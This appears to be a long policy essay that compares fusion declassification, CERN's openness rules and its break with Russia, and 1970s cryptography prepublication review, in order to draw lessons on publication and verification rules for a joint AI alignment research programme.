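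The Department of Energy's *Drawing Back the Curtain of Secrecy* (1999) lists the stages in which fusion research was released. In 1955 the Commission disclosed little more than its interest in fusion and where the work was going on. In 1957 it released much of the theory and the pinch experiments done before May 1956, but no heating method that was a significant step towards a reactor. It also released designs for machine parts, provided they didn't reveal what the parts were for. At a conference on ionised gases in Venice that June, physicists from several countries similarly gave papers on fusion problems, mostly without mentioning fusion, and recognised one another's secret work from the contents.

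On 30 August 1958 Strauss and his British counterpart, Sir John Cockcroft, announced that their countries had declassified their fusion programmes, according to *Restrictions On Atomic Secrets Eased By Allies* (1958) in New Zealand's The Press. The United Nations conference on the peaceful uses of atomic energy opened in Geneva two days later. The Soviet Union also declassified its papers and published them in four volumes. Scientists submitted more than a hundred papers on fusion, including 65 American, 14 Soviet and 9 British. The Americans shipped four working fusion devices to Geneva as part of an exhibit that cost $4.5 million. According to Time's *Monster Conference* (1958), the devices flashed like lightning when switched on.

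### Why the secrecy ended

Slow progress was probably the main reason for opening up fusion research. Kurchatov began to open the Soviet programme when it was doing badly, and Vance wanted more scientists because the Americans needed a discovery. Richard Post, who led fusion research at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, gave the same explanation in the laboratory's *Project Sherwood and magnetic fusion*, saying that physicists had realised the problem would be long and difficult and that everyone would gain from sharing information freely.

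The military value of fusion machines had also shrunk. By the late 1950s ordinary fission reactors could already breed bomb material, and governments were declassifying their designs. Fusion machines did not work, so they posed no threat by comparison. As a precaution, the Commission in 1958 still kept secret any fusion device with a weapons application.

Prestige explains the timing of declassification better than the decision to declassify. The Commission voted in 1956, before the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957 and Harwell made its ZETA claim three months later. Neither event could have influenced the vote, but both may well have influenced how fast the Commission moved afterwards. The Geneva conference then served as a deadline, and no government wanted to arrive with less to show than its rivals. Felice Ippolito, an Italian official at the conference, noticed that the Soviet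 delegates were open about fusion and "tight" about everything else nuclear. He thought this was probably because fusion was still at a "university stage". Any ranking of the causes is provisional because, as Curli notes, most documents on nuclear fusion remain classified.

Pooling did help. Eduard Hintz, then a young physicist at Aachen, drove to the Geneva conference with three colleagues, largely at their own expense. By 1961 his group was presenting results from a new experiment, and in 1971, at Jülich, the group reached 100 million degrees. Vance had hoped for this kind of progress, although Aachen's first experiments predated the conference. An American physicist who attended the secret seminars at Los Alamos recalled in Inference, a science review, that the Russians had more to teach than to learn.

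While the programmes were secret, each country had developed its own ring-shaped machine. Sharing also carried a risk that the commissioners had not discussed, and it nearly led the Soviet Union to abandon the best of these machines, the tokamak. The American stellarator drew the most attention at Geneva, and Kurchatov urged his engineers to build one in place of the tokamak they had planned. Shafranov and a colleague argued for the tokamak, and it was built as T-3. A decade later, its results persuaded laboratories around the world to build tokamaks.

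### The rules for laser fusion

At Geneva the US delegation told the press that ideas about fusion should never again be "born classified", meaning secret from the moment someone has them. But from 1964 the Commission classified powerful lasers and any use of a laser to ignite fusion fuel.

*Lasers and Laser Applications*, an Atomic Energy Commission bulletin of April 1969, set out a policy agreed with the Defense Department. Work on confining or compressing a plasma was unclassified if it used electromagnetic fields, but secret if it used the inertia of surrounding matter. Researchers could still discuss heating a uniform piece of fuel with a laser. The Soviet physicists Basov and Krokhin had publicly analysed such heating, without an implosion, in 1963.

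The Atomic Energy Commission's *Lasers and Their Applications*, issued in July 1970, widened the rules. It covered theory as well as experiments, so a physicist could produce secret information through calculation alone. Calculations of how laser light might implode material to high compression were secret, and so was the idea of shaping the pulse so that the pressure started low and rose as the capsule shrank.

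Later that year the Atomic Energy Commission reissued the bulletin and defined high compression as tenfold or more. It wanted a "safe, quantitative boundary" between a fusion explosion and a controlled burn. The caution was reasonable, because even a pellet design that failed might contain a sound idea for a weapon. But Lindl's figures for a useful energy source imply compression of about two thousandfold, so a limit of ten covered nearly everything a civilian researcher would want to study.

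The Commission and its successor, the Department of Energy, then slowly relaxed their restrictions. In 1972 the Commission released the idea of imploding a uniform pellet with a shaped laser pulse, and Nuckolls published a paper on it in *Nature* that year. In 1979 the Department admitted that X-rays could compress the fuel in some targets. It did not disclose until 1990 that a hohlraum has holes in its wall, or how many there are and where they are relative to each other. Researchers could show approved sketches of a hohlraum as long as they left out the dimensions.

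Meanwhile, other countries built their own lasers. Lindl lists facilities for indirect-drive experiments in Japan, France, Russia, Germany and China. Japan and Germany are the most telling cases because neither had nuclear weapons, so their physicists could not have borrowed the ideas from a weapons program of their own.

The Department lifted most of the restrictions in December 1993. It noted in its announcement that foreign researchers were publishing work that often duplicated earlier American results, according to Physics Today's *Veil of Secrecy is Lifted from Parts of Livermore's Laser Fusion Program* (1994). The decision was also part of an "openness initiative" by the energy secretary, Hazel O'Leary, and the Department linked its wider openness programme to the end of the Cold War. Foreign publication alone had not been enough to get the restrictions lifted, and O'Leary's willingness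 to lift them may have made the difference.

The new rules also set numerical limits, but in different places. They released nearly all information on hohlraums that reached at most about 4 million degrees, and on capsules that were less than a centimetre across and absorbed less than 10 megajoules. These limits were just high enough to cover the National Ignition Facility, a much larger laser that Livermore was then planning, which was to heat hohlraums to about 3.5 million degrees with 1.8 megajoules of light. Capsules that contained bomb material or imitated a weapon stayed secret, as did most results from classified computer programs. A later Department of Energy order, the *Declassification Determination*, released the output of one of these programs, LASNEX, for unclassified targets.

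### What the secrecy had hidden

Lindl's review, published two years after the decision, suggests how much outsiders had missed. He wrote that American research on indirect drive had been "largely classified" for two decades. Sublette counted 57 unpublished documents among the review's 266 references, most of them Livermore reports that had been secret until then. The count is a crude measure, since a report may hold one important result or none, but the previously secret material was concentrated in the sections on hohlraums. Livermore scientists had described their progress in general terms, but until 1995 outsiders had not seen the designs and measurements they needed to judge it.

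The 1993 decision did not release data from Halite/Centurion, a programme in which Livermore and Los Alamos tested fusion capsules from 1978 to 1988 with the radiation from underground nuclear explosions in Nevada. Lindl wrote that the tests put to rest "fundamental questions" about whether high energy gains were feasible. Without the data, his readers could not check this claim, which was a major part of the case for building a laser that would cost about $1 billion. In 1998 the Department released capsule data for unclassified designs, though no outsider could repeat an experiment that needed a nuclear explosion.

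### Three questions for alignment research

Decisions about whether to declassify fusion research depend on how far the research is from a weapon, whether others are discovering the same things, and how much everyone would gain by pooling their work.

| Decision | Distance from a weapon | Discovery abroad | Gain from pooling | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Magnetic fusion, 1956–58 | Far, since no machine worked well enough to breed bomb material | Three countries had similar programmes | The main reason the commissioners gave | Open |
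| Laser fusion, 1969–70 | Close, since pellets and bombs both compress their fuel | Laser heating was public, implosion was not | Not discussed in the bulletins | Secret |
| Laser fusion, 1993 | Close, but numerical limits separated most civilian work | Foreign groups were publishing the same physics | A long-standing wish of researchers in the field | Mostly open |

An alignment result's distance from a weapon is the number of difficult steps that remain after someone has read about it. A tool that detects deception in a model leaves an attacker with about as many steps as before, but a reliable method for removing a model's safeguards leaves almost nothing to do, because capable models are available to download. Partners in a joint programme could set numerical limits, as the fusion officials did, such as agreeing to publish any training method that raises a model's general ability by less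 than a stated amount. They should choose the number as the Department did in 1993, by finding out what legitimate research needs. A limit as strict as the tenfold rule would prevent publication across the whole field, because most useful training methods improve ability a little.

Independent discovery should count for more in decisions to declassify AI research than it did in fusion. With open-weight models only months behind the best public closed ones, a secret about methods may not last long. The Department took years to respond to foreign work on laser fusion, and until it did, its own scientists could not openly discuss what others were publishing. A joint programme could avoid this by giving every restriction an end date and lifting it early if someone else publishes an equivalent result. However, under American rules dating from 1946, an unauthorised publication does not declassify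 a secret. This is sensible, because a rival could learn from official confirmation which of many published ideas works. Early release should therefore apply only to results that others have demonstrated, not to rumours or untested proposals.

The gain from pooling depends on whether outsiders can do the work. A university group could build a small pinch in the 1950s and can study an open-weight model today. Publishing an interpretability tool therefore brings in many more people than publishing a finding that only makes sense inside one company's closed model. Pooling also lets outsiders check results, a benefit the commissioners did not mention in 1956. If a company says that its model is honest but withholds the evidence, outsiders cannot check the claim, just as Lindl's readers could not check the results of the Nevada tests.

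Strauss's worry that the rival also gains still applies, and RAND makes much the same objection to technical cooperation with China. Strauss's colleagues responded by releasing the basic science and keeping the important technology secret. That division is weaker in AI, where the description of a training method is most of the technology.

### Where the comparison fails

Governments declassified magnetic fusion research when fusion looked far from use. At Geneva in 1958, nearly all the scientists thought practical power was many years off, and Edward Teller, a designer of the hydrogen bomb, did not expect it before the end of the century. Nobody gave up a product or a military advantage by sharing the research. AI is already in use, and armies and companies pay for better versions of it, so a government that shares AI research today may be giving up a commercial or military advantage.

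American policy on uranium enrichment may be a better guide to how governments treat research that is close to working. Under a 1967 rule, work on most new enrichment methods was unclassified until the method showed reasonable potential to produce practical quantities of bomb material, at which point all further work became secret. A similar rule for alignment would let researchers publish methods that fail but make successful ones secret, just when outsiders most needed to check them.

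Governments controlled the fusion programmes, so two officials could announce that the secrecy was over. But companies hold most of the secrets about the leading AI models, and a government that wanted to disclose them would need the companies' consent or a law. AI research also moves faster. Laser fusion survived two decades of secrecy because nobody was close to building a fusion power station, but a finding about how to control today's AI models could be out of date within a year or two.

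A joint programme should therefore decide what it will publish before it has results that anyone wants to keep secret. The partners would need to put this decision in a binding agreement, since the American promise at Geneva lasted only six years.

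## Choosing the subject and the members: CERN

Twelve European governments made a binding promise of this kind in 1953, when they signed the treaty that founded CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva. CERN has published its results ever since, which is one reason people now propose a "CERN for AI". But the promise was easy to keep because the governments had chosen a subject in which they had few secrets.

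### Article II

Particle physicists study the smallest constituents of matter. They use accelerators to collide particles at close to the speed of light, then work out what the collisions produced. Most of the new particles decay almost at once, and nobody has found a way to make a weapon from them. The largest accelerators also cost more than most countries would spend alone, so CERN's founders could gain a lot from sharing one at little risk.

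Article II of CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953) limits CERN to research "of a pure scientific and fundamental character" and closely related work. It then says, in a single sentence, that CERN "shall have no concern with work for military requirements" and must publish its results or otherwise make them generally available. The two rules support each other, because a laboratory that did military work would soon have results to keep secret, and an army has little reason to pay for research that its enemies can read.

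The article then lists what CERN may do, down to the types of accelerator. Two thirds of all member states must approve a new programme, so a director who wanted to move into a more sensitive field would have to persuade the governments first.

The Convention requires less of the member states than of CERN itself. They must help people and technical information move between countries, but a state may withhold information if it thinks sharing it would harm its security. Britain could therefore join while running its own nuclear weapons programme. A joint alignment programme could copy this arrangement by applying the duty to publish only to what the programme itself produced, so that no government or company would have to open its own files to join.

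### The rules in practice

*Science for Peace and the need for Civil Clauses* (Altmann, Amaldi and colleagues, 2025) argues for keeping military work out of civilian laboratories. It includes an account of Article II by John Ellis, a theoretical physicist who has worked with CERN for decades. Ellis once accompanied a CERN director-general to a foreign institute to discuss working together. While Ellis was out of the room for a few minutes, the hosts mentioned that they worked on military lasers. He returned to a distinctly chillier meeting, which soon ended. CERN dropped another possible partner after finding out that it worked on ballistic missiles.

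Some of CERN's partners carry out military research, but a fence on their campuses separates it from the civilian work, and CERN collaborates only with people on the civilian side. Non-member countries sign agreements to use the results of the cooperation only for non-military purposes. Ellis admits that CERN can hardly check whether each of its roughly 12,000 external researchers respects this. CERN also cannot stop a weapons designer from reading its papers. In effect, Article II controls what CERN works on and with whom, but not how the results are later used.

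Ellis believes that CERN has always applied the rule strictly, though there was at least one grey area. In the late 1970s, some CERN staff explored whether accelerator beams could drive inertial-confinement fusion, a field that was still partly secret.

CERN requires open-access publication for all its research. Since 2014, a CERN-hosted international partnership of libraries and funders has paid most of the field's main journals to make their particle physics articles free to read, at no charge to authors. CERN has extended open access to software and hardware designs. According to the CERN Council's *Two-Hundred-and-Twenty-Fifth Session of the Council* (2025), CERN will also host Open Research Europe, an open-access publishing platform, for a five-year pilot.

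The main experiments at CERN's largest accelerator release their data later than their papers. Under a 2020 policy, they begin to release research-quality data about five years after a period of data-taking ends, and aim to release all of it by the time each experiment closes. The delay is there to let the people who spent years building the detector use the data first and to give them time to calibrate and document it, not for security. The experiments generally do not release the raw detector signals, which take up enormous storage and which few outsiders could interpret.

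### Checking a result nobody else can repeat

No other laboratory has anything as powerful as CERN's Large Hadron Collider (LHC), a 27-kilometre ring in which beams of protons collide, so nobody else can repeat its experiments. Physicists therefore built two large general-purpose detectors, ATLAS and CMS, at different points on the ring. Their designs differ a good deal; for example, ATLAS measures the energy of photons (particles of light) with lead plates in liquid argon, while CMS uses tens of thousands of crystals. About 3,000 scientists worked on each detector at the time of the Higgs boson's discovery, and each group analysed its own data. A fault in one detector or its software would be unlikely to produce the same false result in the other.

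Each collaboration also reviews its own work before sending it to a journal. Members who didn't do the analysis question those who did, and the whole collaboration can comment on the draft. Physicists often work "blind" too, meaning they decide how to select and analyse the data before they look at the part where a discovery would show up. This stops them from adjusting the method, perhaps without noticing, until it gives the answer they hope for.

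The discovery was the Higgs boson, a particle that theorists predicted in 1964 as part of an explanation of why some other particles have mass. It decays too fast for a detector to record directly, sometimes leaving two photons and sometimes four electrons or muons (heavier relatives of electrons). Ordinary collisions can leave the same traces, so the physicists looked for an excess of such events at one particular mass. In its search for four electrons or muons, ATLAS found 13 events close to the relevant mass, where it expected about 5 from ordinary processes.

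CMS had kept its 2012 analysis blind until about three weeks before the announcement. On 4 July 2012 both collaborations presented their results at CERN, and they published fuller versions that September.

| | ATLAS | CMS |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Strength of the excess, 4 July 2012 | 5.0 sigma | 4.9 sigma |
| Strength in the published paper | 5.9 sigma | 5.0 sigma |
| Mass in the published paper | 126.0 GeV | 125.3 GeV |

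Physicists usually require 5 sigma before they claim a discovery. If no new particle existed, random variation would produce an excess at least that strong at a given mass only about once in 3.5 million tries. The two measured masses agreed within their margins of error. CMS has since released much of the data it used, along with example code, so outsiders can redo a simplified version of the analysis.

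A second detector does not catch every error, because ATLAS and CMS depend on the same accelerator and on much of the same theory and simulation software. Their electronics also discard nearly all collisions within moments because there are far too many to store, and no later data release can recover them. Sometimes the two detectors agree by chance. In December 2015 both reported a modest excess of photon pairs at about 750 GeV, 3.6 sigma in ATLAS and 2.6 in CMS. Theorists wrote hundreds of papers about the excess, but by August 2016 it had disappeared as more data was collected.

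Even so, this is close to outside verification. Most of the scientists work for universities and institutes in other countries, and neither collaboration controls the other. Alignment researchers could use the same method on a closed AI model, which would take the place of the accelerator. Two teams could test the model separately, each using its own methods, fixed in advance, and compare results only at the end. The company would not have to publish the model's weights. The check would be worth much less if the company picked both teams or gave both the same selection of records, because the teams would then share the company's mistakes.

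### Why CERN did not take up fusion

CERN came close to choosing a more sensitive subject in 1958. It was two years from completing its first large accelerator, and its managers worried that the engineers would then leave. John Adams, who led the accelerator's construction, wanted CERN to look into fusion, which also involves controlling charged particles with magnetic fields. The main fusion powers were about to declassify their magnetic fusion research, and Euratom, a new atomic energy agency with six member states, had a large budget. *Fusion divided* (Hof, 2025) uses the archives to explain why the plan failed.

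CERN's scientific advisers had doubts about the work. Werner Heisenberg, the German representative, said it would require a costly new machine. His British colleague Patrick Blackett thought it went beyond basic research and could lead to trouble over patents. The director-general, Cornelis Bakker, replied that it must not change CERN's policy of being "a completely open institute". The advisers agreed to a joint study with Euratom after their chairman argued that the study could leave out practical applications.

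The member governments were harder to persuade. In June the countries outside Euratom, including Britain, blocked the proposal. Britain was the only fusion power among CERN's members and did not want to help create competitors. It proposed a weaker study group, with Euratom as an observer, that would survey the field but do no research and make no binding recommendations. The Council of member states accepted this. H. L. Verry, an adviser to the British delegation, said privately that others might see Britain's efforts as "sabotage". A week later Britain signed an agreement with the United States that restored their cooperation on nuclear weapons. Hof thinks the British feared that sharing too much about fusion in Europe would threaten this privileged position.

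In 1959 the study group advised against a joint European laboratory, and CERN's management decided to stay out of fusion, a field with commercial and strategic importance. CERN's leading plasma researcher left for a Euratom group in Italy, and Adams returned to Britain to run its new fusion laboratory at Culham. The group kept meeting until 1964, by which time Adams described it as "more or less a private club".

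The opponents had a respectable argument in Article II, but Hof's evidence suggests that British interests mattered more. Even after declassification, fusion was a poor subject for CERN because governments still hoped to get ahead in it. Much alignment research has the same problem. A training method may be legal to publish, but a company that expects it to improve its products will not want to develop it jointly with competitors.

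Rivalry ruled out joint fusion research only for a time. By 1970 the British atomic authority had concluded that closer collaboration was becoming important because the next experiments would require very large equipment. Britain joined Euratom in 1973, and the Joint European Torus, a shared fusion machine, began operating at Culham in 1983.

### Working with the Soviet bloc

CERN's membership was political from the start. According to CERN's *Our Member States*, the twelve founders were Western or neutral countries plus Yugoslavia, which left in 1961. Poland became the first former Soviet-bloc country to join, in 1991. Any existing member could have blocked a Soviet ally from joining, because CERN's Convention requires a unanimous vote to admit a new state.

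CERN dealt with the East through separate agreements. Its main partner was the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research (JINR) at Dubna, north of Moscow, which the Soviet Union and its allies had founded in 1956 as their own international laboratory. *News from the June 2024 CERN Council Session* (Gianotti, 2024) dates the collaboration to 1957. CERN signed its first formal agreement with the Soviet Union itself in 1967. CERN supplied equipment for a new Soviet accelerator at Serpukhov, then the most powerful in the world, and Western physicists did experiments there.

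The cooperation outlasted the Soviet invasions of Czechoslovakia and Afghanistan. After the Cold War, Russian institutes helped to build the LHC's detectors. One of them, CMS, contains brass from more than a million old Soviet navy shell casings, according to Physics Today's *With no end in sight for the war in Ukraine* (2024). Before 2022, CERN had excluded a country's scientists only once, in 1993, when it carried out a mandatory UN Security Council decision against Serbia and Montenegro.

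### The break with Russia

Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022. Two weeks later the CERN Council suspended Russia's observer status and ruled out new collaborations with Russian institutes. In June it said it intended to end the cooperation agreements with Russia and Belarus when they expired in 2024, but would keep monitoring events. Meduza's *Concerning CERN* (2024) reports that scientists from Russian institutes who already had CERN passes could keep working there until 30 November 2024, while CERN issued no new passes to people from Russian or Belarusian institutions.

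The members held the final vote in secret in December 2023. The Geneva Observer's *The Inside Story of How CERN Sanctioned Russia* reports that 17 voted to end the agreement with Russia and six abstained: Hungary, Israel, Italy, Serbia, Slovakia and Switzerland. CERN (2023) announced that relations with Belarusian institutions would end on 27 June 2024 and with Russian ones on 30 November 2024. Russian and Belarusian scientists who worked for institutions elsewhere could stay.

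About 1,000 scientists from institutes in Russia worked at CERN before the invasion, several hundred of them from JINR. By September 2024, fewer than 500 people faced exclusion, according to a CERN spokesman in Dawn's *500 scientists to be impacted if Europe lab cuts Russia ties*. The Kyiv Independent's *CERN ends cooperation with Russian institutes* (2024) put the number at about 350 when the agreement ended. Some had avoided exclusion by changing employers. Physics Today reports that about 90 had found positions in Europe or the United States, with priority for people who could not safely go home and those essential to the experiments.

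CERN also lost Russian money and equipment. CERN and its partners had to replace 2.3 million Swiss francs a year for running the experiments and 50 million francs' worth of contributions to upgrades. About 100 doctoral students had to leave, but they kept access to CERN's data for a year so that they could finish their theses.

JINR was the exception. In June 2024 the Council considered ending that agreement too, but the proposal fell short of the required two-thirds majority. Many countries abstained and only Hungary clearly opposed it, according to Swissinfo's *CERN has not completely cut ties with Russia*. CERN's agreements renew automatically unless one side gives notice, so abstaining helped JINR. Existing joint work could continue, but only with scientists already involved, and no new projects could start.

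Supporters of the break pointed out that Russian scientific institutes had publicly backed the war. Some wanted CERN to break with JINR as well. Tetiana Hryn'ova, a Ukrainian physicist on ATLAS, told Physics Today that JINR worked with at least 78 Russian institutes under sanctions for obtaining or trying to obtain supplies for the Russian military, and that Russia provided nearly 80% of JINR's budget. Borys Grynyov, Ukraine's delegate on the CERN Council, had complained after the June vote that some of JINR's research could also serve military purposes. According to Swissinfo, a CERN spokesman replied that all of CERN's collaborations were peaceful and that relations with JINR had become symbolic.

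Altmann and colleagues object that CERN had never imposed such sanctions without a UN mandate. They say CERN lost knowledge and skills, and that embittered physicists may turn to military work. Many of those expelled say they would refuse to come back. Gerson Sher, who spent decades promoting American scientific cooperation with the Soviet Union and its successors, expects relations to resume when the war ends. He rejects the comparison with the Cold War because this war is "hot". Both sides rely partly on predictions that nobody can test yet.

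The Council gave the invasion of Ukraine as its reason for excluding every institute in Russia except JINR, whatever the institute worked on. Under Article II, CERN could have acted on less political grounds by examining each Russian institute and dropping those that did military research without keeping it separate from their other work. The Council's decision was a judgment about a government's conduct, which a strictly scientific membership rule would not have produced.

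The position had changed little by 2026. *Two Hundred and Twenty-Eighth Session of the Council* (2026), the CERN Council's published record of its June meeting, lists no decision on Russia or JINR. That month, JINR (2026) reported that one of its groups had presented its work on the ATLAS experiment. Ukraine is an associate member, and CERN has joined an international coalition to support Ukrainian science.

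### What the partners of an alignment programme could copy

CERN's openness lasted because its members had little to gain from secrecy. Alignment research as a whole is not as harmless as CERN's subject, but interpretability tools for open-weight models and standards for reporting incidents come fairly close. A programme that started with these could promise to publish everything and probably keep that promise. Training methods and weapons-related tests would need different rules, and adding them to the same programme would put the promise at risk, as adding fusion might have done at CERN.

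The founders should also expect to lose a partner, and agree beforehand who would take over its tasks and what would happen to its staff and students. CERN had more than two years to arrange this because the Council let the agreement with Russia expire. A partner in an alignment programme might have to leave much faster, perhaps knowing unpublished test questions or weaknesses in another partner's model.

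Physicists in Moscow can still read CERN's papers, download the data it has released and look for mistakes. Outsiders who can check a closed AI model only through secure access would lose that ability as soon as the owner cut them off. The programme should therefore publish as much of the evidence as it safely can while the partners are still on good terms.

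## Reviewing papers before publication: cryptography and influenza research

A promise to publish whatever is safe does not specify who decides what is safe. In fusion research, governments decided because they ran the programmes. The academic cryptographers of the 1970s had no security clearances and used no secret documents, but the US National Security Agency (NSA) believed that some of their papers could seriously damage its work. After four years of argument, the two sides agreed to voluntary prepublication review. Influenza researchers had a similar argument in 2011, with a different outcome.

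### Why the NSA wanted to see the papers

A cipher scrambles a message with a secret number called a key. Until the 1970s the sender and the recipient needed the same key and had to exchange it safely beforehand. In November 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published a way to avoid this exchange. Each person has a public key, which anyone can use to scramble a message to them, and a private key that unscrambles it. The next year Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) devised a practical version, RSA. Computers can easily multiply two very large prime numbers but have great difficulty working out the primes from the product, and RSA relied on this difference.

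Banks and companies could use these ideas to protect their data, but so could foreign governments whose messages the NSA was trying to read. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) describes the agency's worries that foreign governments might adopt ciphers it could not break, notice weaknesses in the ones they already had, or learn something that helped them read American messages. The secrets had to last because cipher machines stay in use for a long time. Some American equipment dated from shortly after the Second World War, and the NSA was designing new equipment to serve until 2030.

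The NSA had already lost a secret to independent discovery. According to *American Cryptology during the Cold War, 1945-1989* (Johnson, 1998), a history written for the agency, government cryptographers had found the RSA technique five years before MIT did and still regarded it as secret.

The NSA first tried to influence funding. In the spring of 1977, two of its officials visited the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funded some academic cryptography. The NSF agreed to send cryptography proposals to the NSA for comment, but said it would ignore any objection that came without reasons. These reviews caught little. The NSA had already seen the proposal that led to RSA and let it through because, in Johnson's account, the wording was too general to reveal the threat. Rivest had not yet discovered RSA, so he could hardly have been more specific.

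### A letter and two secrecy orders

In July 1977 Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which had published Hellman's papers and was about to hold a symposium at Cornell University. He warned that publishing work on encryption could break the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, which classed cryptographic equipment and technical data about it as munitions. Meyer gave only his home address, but journalists at *Science* found out that he worked for the NSA. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Involvement of NSA in the Development of the Data Encryption Standard* (1978) concludes that he wrote on his own initiative.

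According to Corrigan-Gibbs (2014), Hellman had earlier asked the NSA which topics to avoid, but its staff would not tell him. He now asked Stanford's lawyer, John Schwartz, who concluded three days before the symposium that publishing was legal. Schwartz said Stanford would defend Hellman if he was prosecuted, but could not pay his fine or go to jail for him if he lost. Schwartz also advised against letting two graduate students, Ralph Merkle and Steve Pohlig, present their own papers, because the university might find it harder to justify paying their legal costs. On 10 October Hellman gave the students' talks while they stood on the stage, and the government did nothing.

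The MIT group had also stopped sending out its paper for a while, on legal advice. By then *Scientific American* had described RSA, and 7,000 people had written to ask for the paper.

In April 1978 the government used a stronger power, the secrecy order. George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, had applied for a patent on an encryption device. The Patent Office ordered him not to tell anyone but federal agents how it worked, under threat of two years in prison and a $10,000 fine. The order gave no reason or end date and did not mention an appeal. A group of Seattle engineers that included Carl Nicolai received a similar order for a cheap voice scrambler they planned to sell. Newspapers reported both cases, and the government lifted the orders in June and October.

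Inventors who attracted less attention had little recourse. The House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980) found that an agency head's opinion that disclosure would harm national security was enough to justify a secrecy order. The Patent Office could not challenge that opinion, and no court had ever reviewed whether an order was appropriate. The number of orders in force had stayed between 4,100 and 5,100 for two decades, but inventors had filed only 29 compensation claims with the Defense Department since 1945.

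In May 1978 the Justice Department told the president's science adviser that the arms regulations were unconstitutional insofar as they required private scientists to get permission before disclosing cryptographic ideas. The memorandum was not binding, and the regulations stayed in force. The Senate committee found that the NSA had not harassed researchers, but that the vagueness of the rules was bad for research. Researchers who don't know what the rules forbid may also avoid work that is allowed, and nobody can count the papers this prevents.

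### The Study Group's scheme

Admiral Bobby Inman had become director of the NSA at almost the same time as Meyer sent his letter. He first had his lawyers draft a bill to create a board that could restrict sensitive cryptographic material for up to five years, with prison for those who disobeyed. The bill made no progress in Congress. Inman also went to Berkeley to meet a hostile group of professors. They talked past one another for an hour, until the vice chancellor asked his colleagues to suppose that the admiral was telling the truth and say what they would do about it. The discussion that followed led Inman to the American Council on Education, which set up the Public Cryptography Study Group in 1980 with NSF money.

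The nine members included mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's general counsel. They rejected compulsory review because they thought researchers were more likely to cooperate with a voluntary scheme. They also could not properly judge how much secrecy the NSA needed, since none of them had sought a security clearance for the work.

Under a scheme recommended in 1981 for reviewing cryptography papers, the NSA would consult the technical societies and then announce which research areas it wanted to see papers on. An author could send a manuscript to the agency and a journal at the same time. The NSA would return it promptly and explain, as far as it could, any changes or delay it wanted. If the author disagreed, a committee of five would review the paper. The NSA's director would appoint two members and the president's science adviser three. Authors and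 journals would remain free to publish whatever the outcome.

Hellman voted for the scheme, but Davida wrote a minority report against any restraint. He argued that nobody could reliably separate basic research in cryptography from knowledge that applies directly to real systems. He also feared that a voluntary scheme would be a step towards a compulsory one, and that the NSA would cite the group's report as evidence that controls were necessary. The Christian Science Monitor's *A 'threat' to free research* described the opposite danger, that scientists who refused to censor themselves might provoke Congress into passing a harsher law.

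By late 1982 the scheme had handled about 46 papers, according to Wallerstein. The NSA thought two of them affected national security, and in both cases it reached an agreement with the authors. At the time only a few dozen people worked in the field and they published fewer than 100 papers a year, so 46 was a sizable share. Pierce (1984), in *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment*, nevertheless calls the scheme a failure that researchers had "all but officially ignored". He took the phrase from a book published in 1982, when the scheme had barely started, and the number of papers suggests the description was too harsh.

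Later reports are more favourable. The computing society ACM (1994) found the two-year experiment still running after more than a decade. The NSA had made few requests, most of them minor, though some authors had agreed not to publish. ACM saw no long-term chilling effect on research. The National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (1996) agrees, but relies on ACM's report. The NSA even seems to have helped Shamir and his colleagues get a secrecy order lifted from a patent application.

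Davida's fear that review would become compulsory did not come true, at least in that period. It is harder to say whether the scheme protected anything, because the public cannot know what the withheld papers contained. The NSA was dissatisfied with the scheme and worried that a "blockbuster" paper, reporting a radical advance, would get out while a journal and the agency were both reading it.

Inman told Corrigan-Gibbs that the scheme "fell apart" after about ten years because so many people had found uses for cryptography. A worldwide industry could not be expected to send its manuscripts to one office, as a handful of colleagues could. The scheme was still officially in place in 1996, so it seems to have faded without being formally ended. A 1981 study for the NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, had already argued that the government should weigh civilian needs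 for strong encryption before restricting research.

Inman also said that less foreign traffic ended up encrypted than the NSA had expected, because for years few people outside governments wanted the new ciphers. He now thinks he should have asked how quickly the ciphers could protect American companies, and he cites the theft of designs for the F-35 fighter aircraft as evidence. This is one man's recollection, and he had reasons to think well of how things turned out, but he was conceding a point to his old opponents.

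### Bernstein and the export rules

Voluntary review did not change the arms regulations. In the early 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish a paper and computer code for an encryption program called Snuffle. The State Department said he would have to register as an arms dealer and get a licence. He sued in 1995, arguing that the requirement violated his right to free speech.

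In 1996 a federal judge, Marilyn Hall Patel, ruled that source code is speech protected by the First Amendment. Later that year she ruled that the licensing system unlawfully restrained that speech. President Clinton meanwhile moved most commercial encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's export rules, which were somewhat looser but still required licences for much of it. Bernstein challenged the new rules too. An appeals panel ruled for him two to one in May 1999, but the full court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case.

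The full Ninth Circuit never reheard Daniel Bernstein's challenge to the encryption export rules, because the government loosened them in January 2000. People could then post publicly available encryption code online if they notified the government, and companies could export most retail encryption products after a single review. The judge dismissed what was left of the case in 2003 and said Bernstein could return if the government made a concrete threat to enforce the rules against him.

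Bernstein therefore got what he wanted without a binding appeal ruling in his own case. In April 2000, another appeals court held in a case brought by the law professor Peter Junger that source code is protected speech, though the government could still regulate it in some circumstances. How far the protection goes is still in dispute. In February 2026, a third court set out a test for when computer code counts as protected speech, in a case about files for making guns.

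Commercial interests probably mattered as much as constitutional arguments. A 1994 study cited by Johnson counted 1,952 encryption products developed and distributed in 33 countries. American companies were losing sales because of rules meant to protect secrets their foreign competitors already had.

### Why a cipher needs enemies

Openness also won because secrecy makes a cipher harder to trust. Nobody knows how to prove that a practical cipher is unbreakable, so the best evidence of its security is that many capable people have tried to break it and failed. They can only try if they know how it works. Cryptographers therefore design ciphers to stay secure even when an enemy knows everything except the key.

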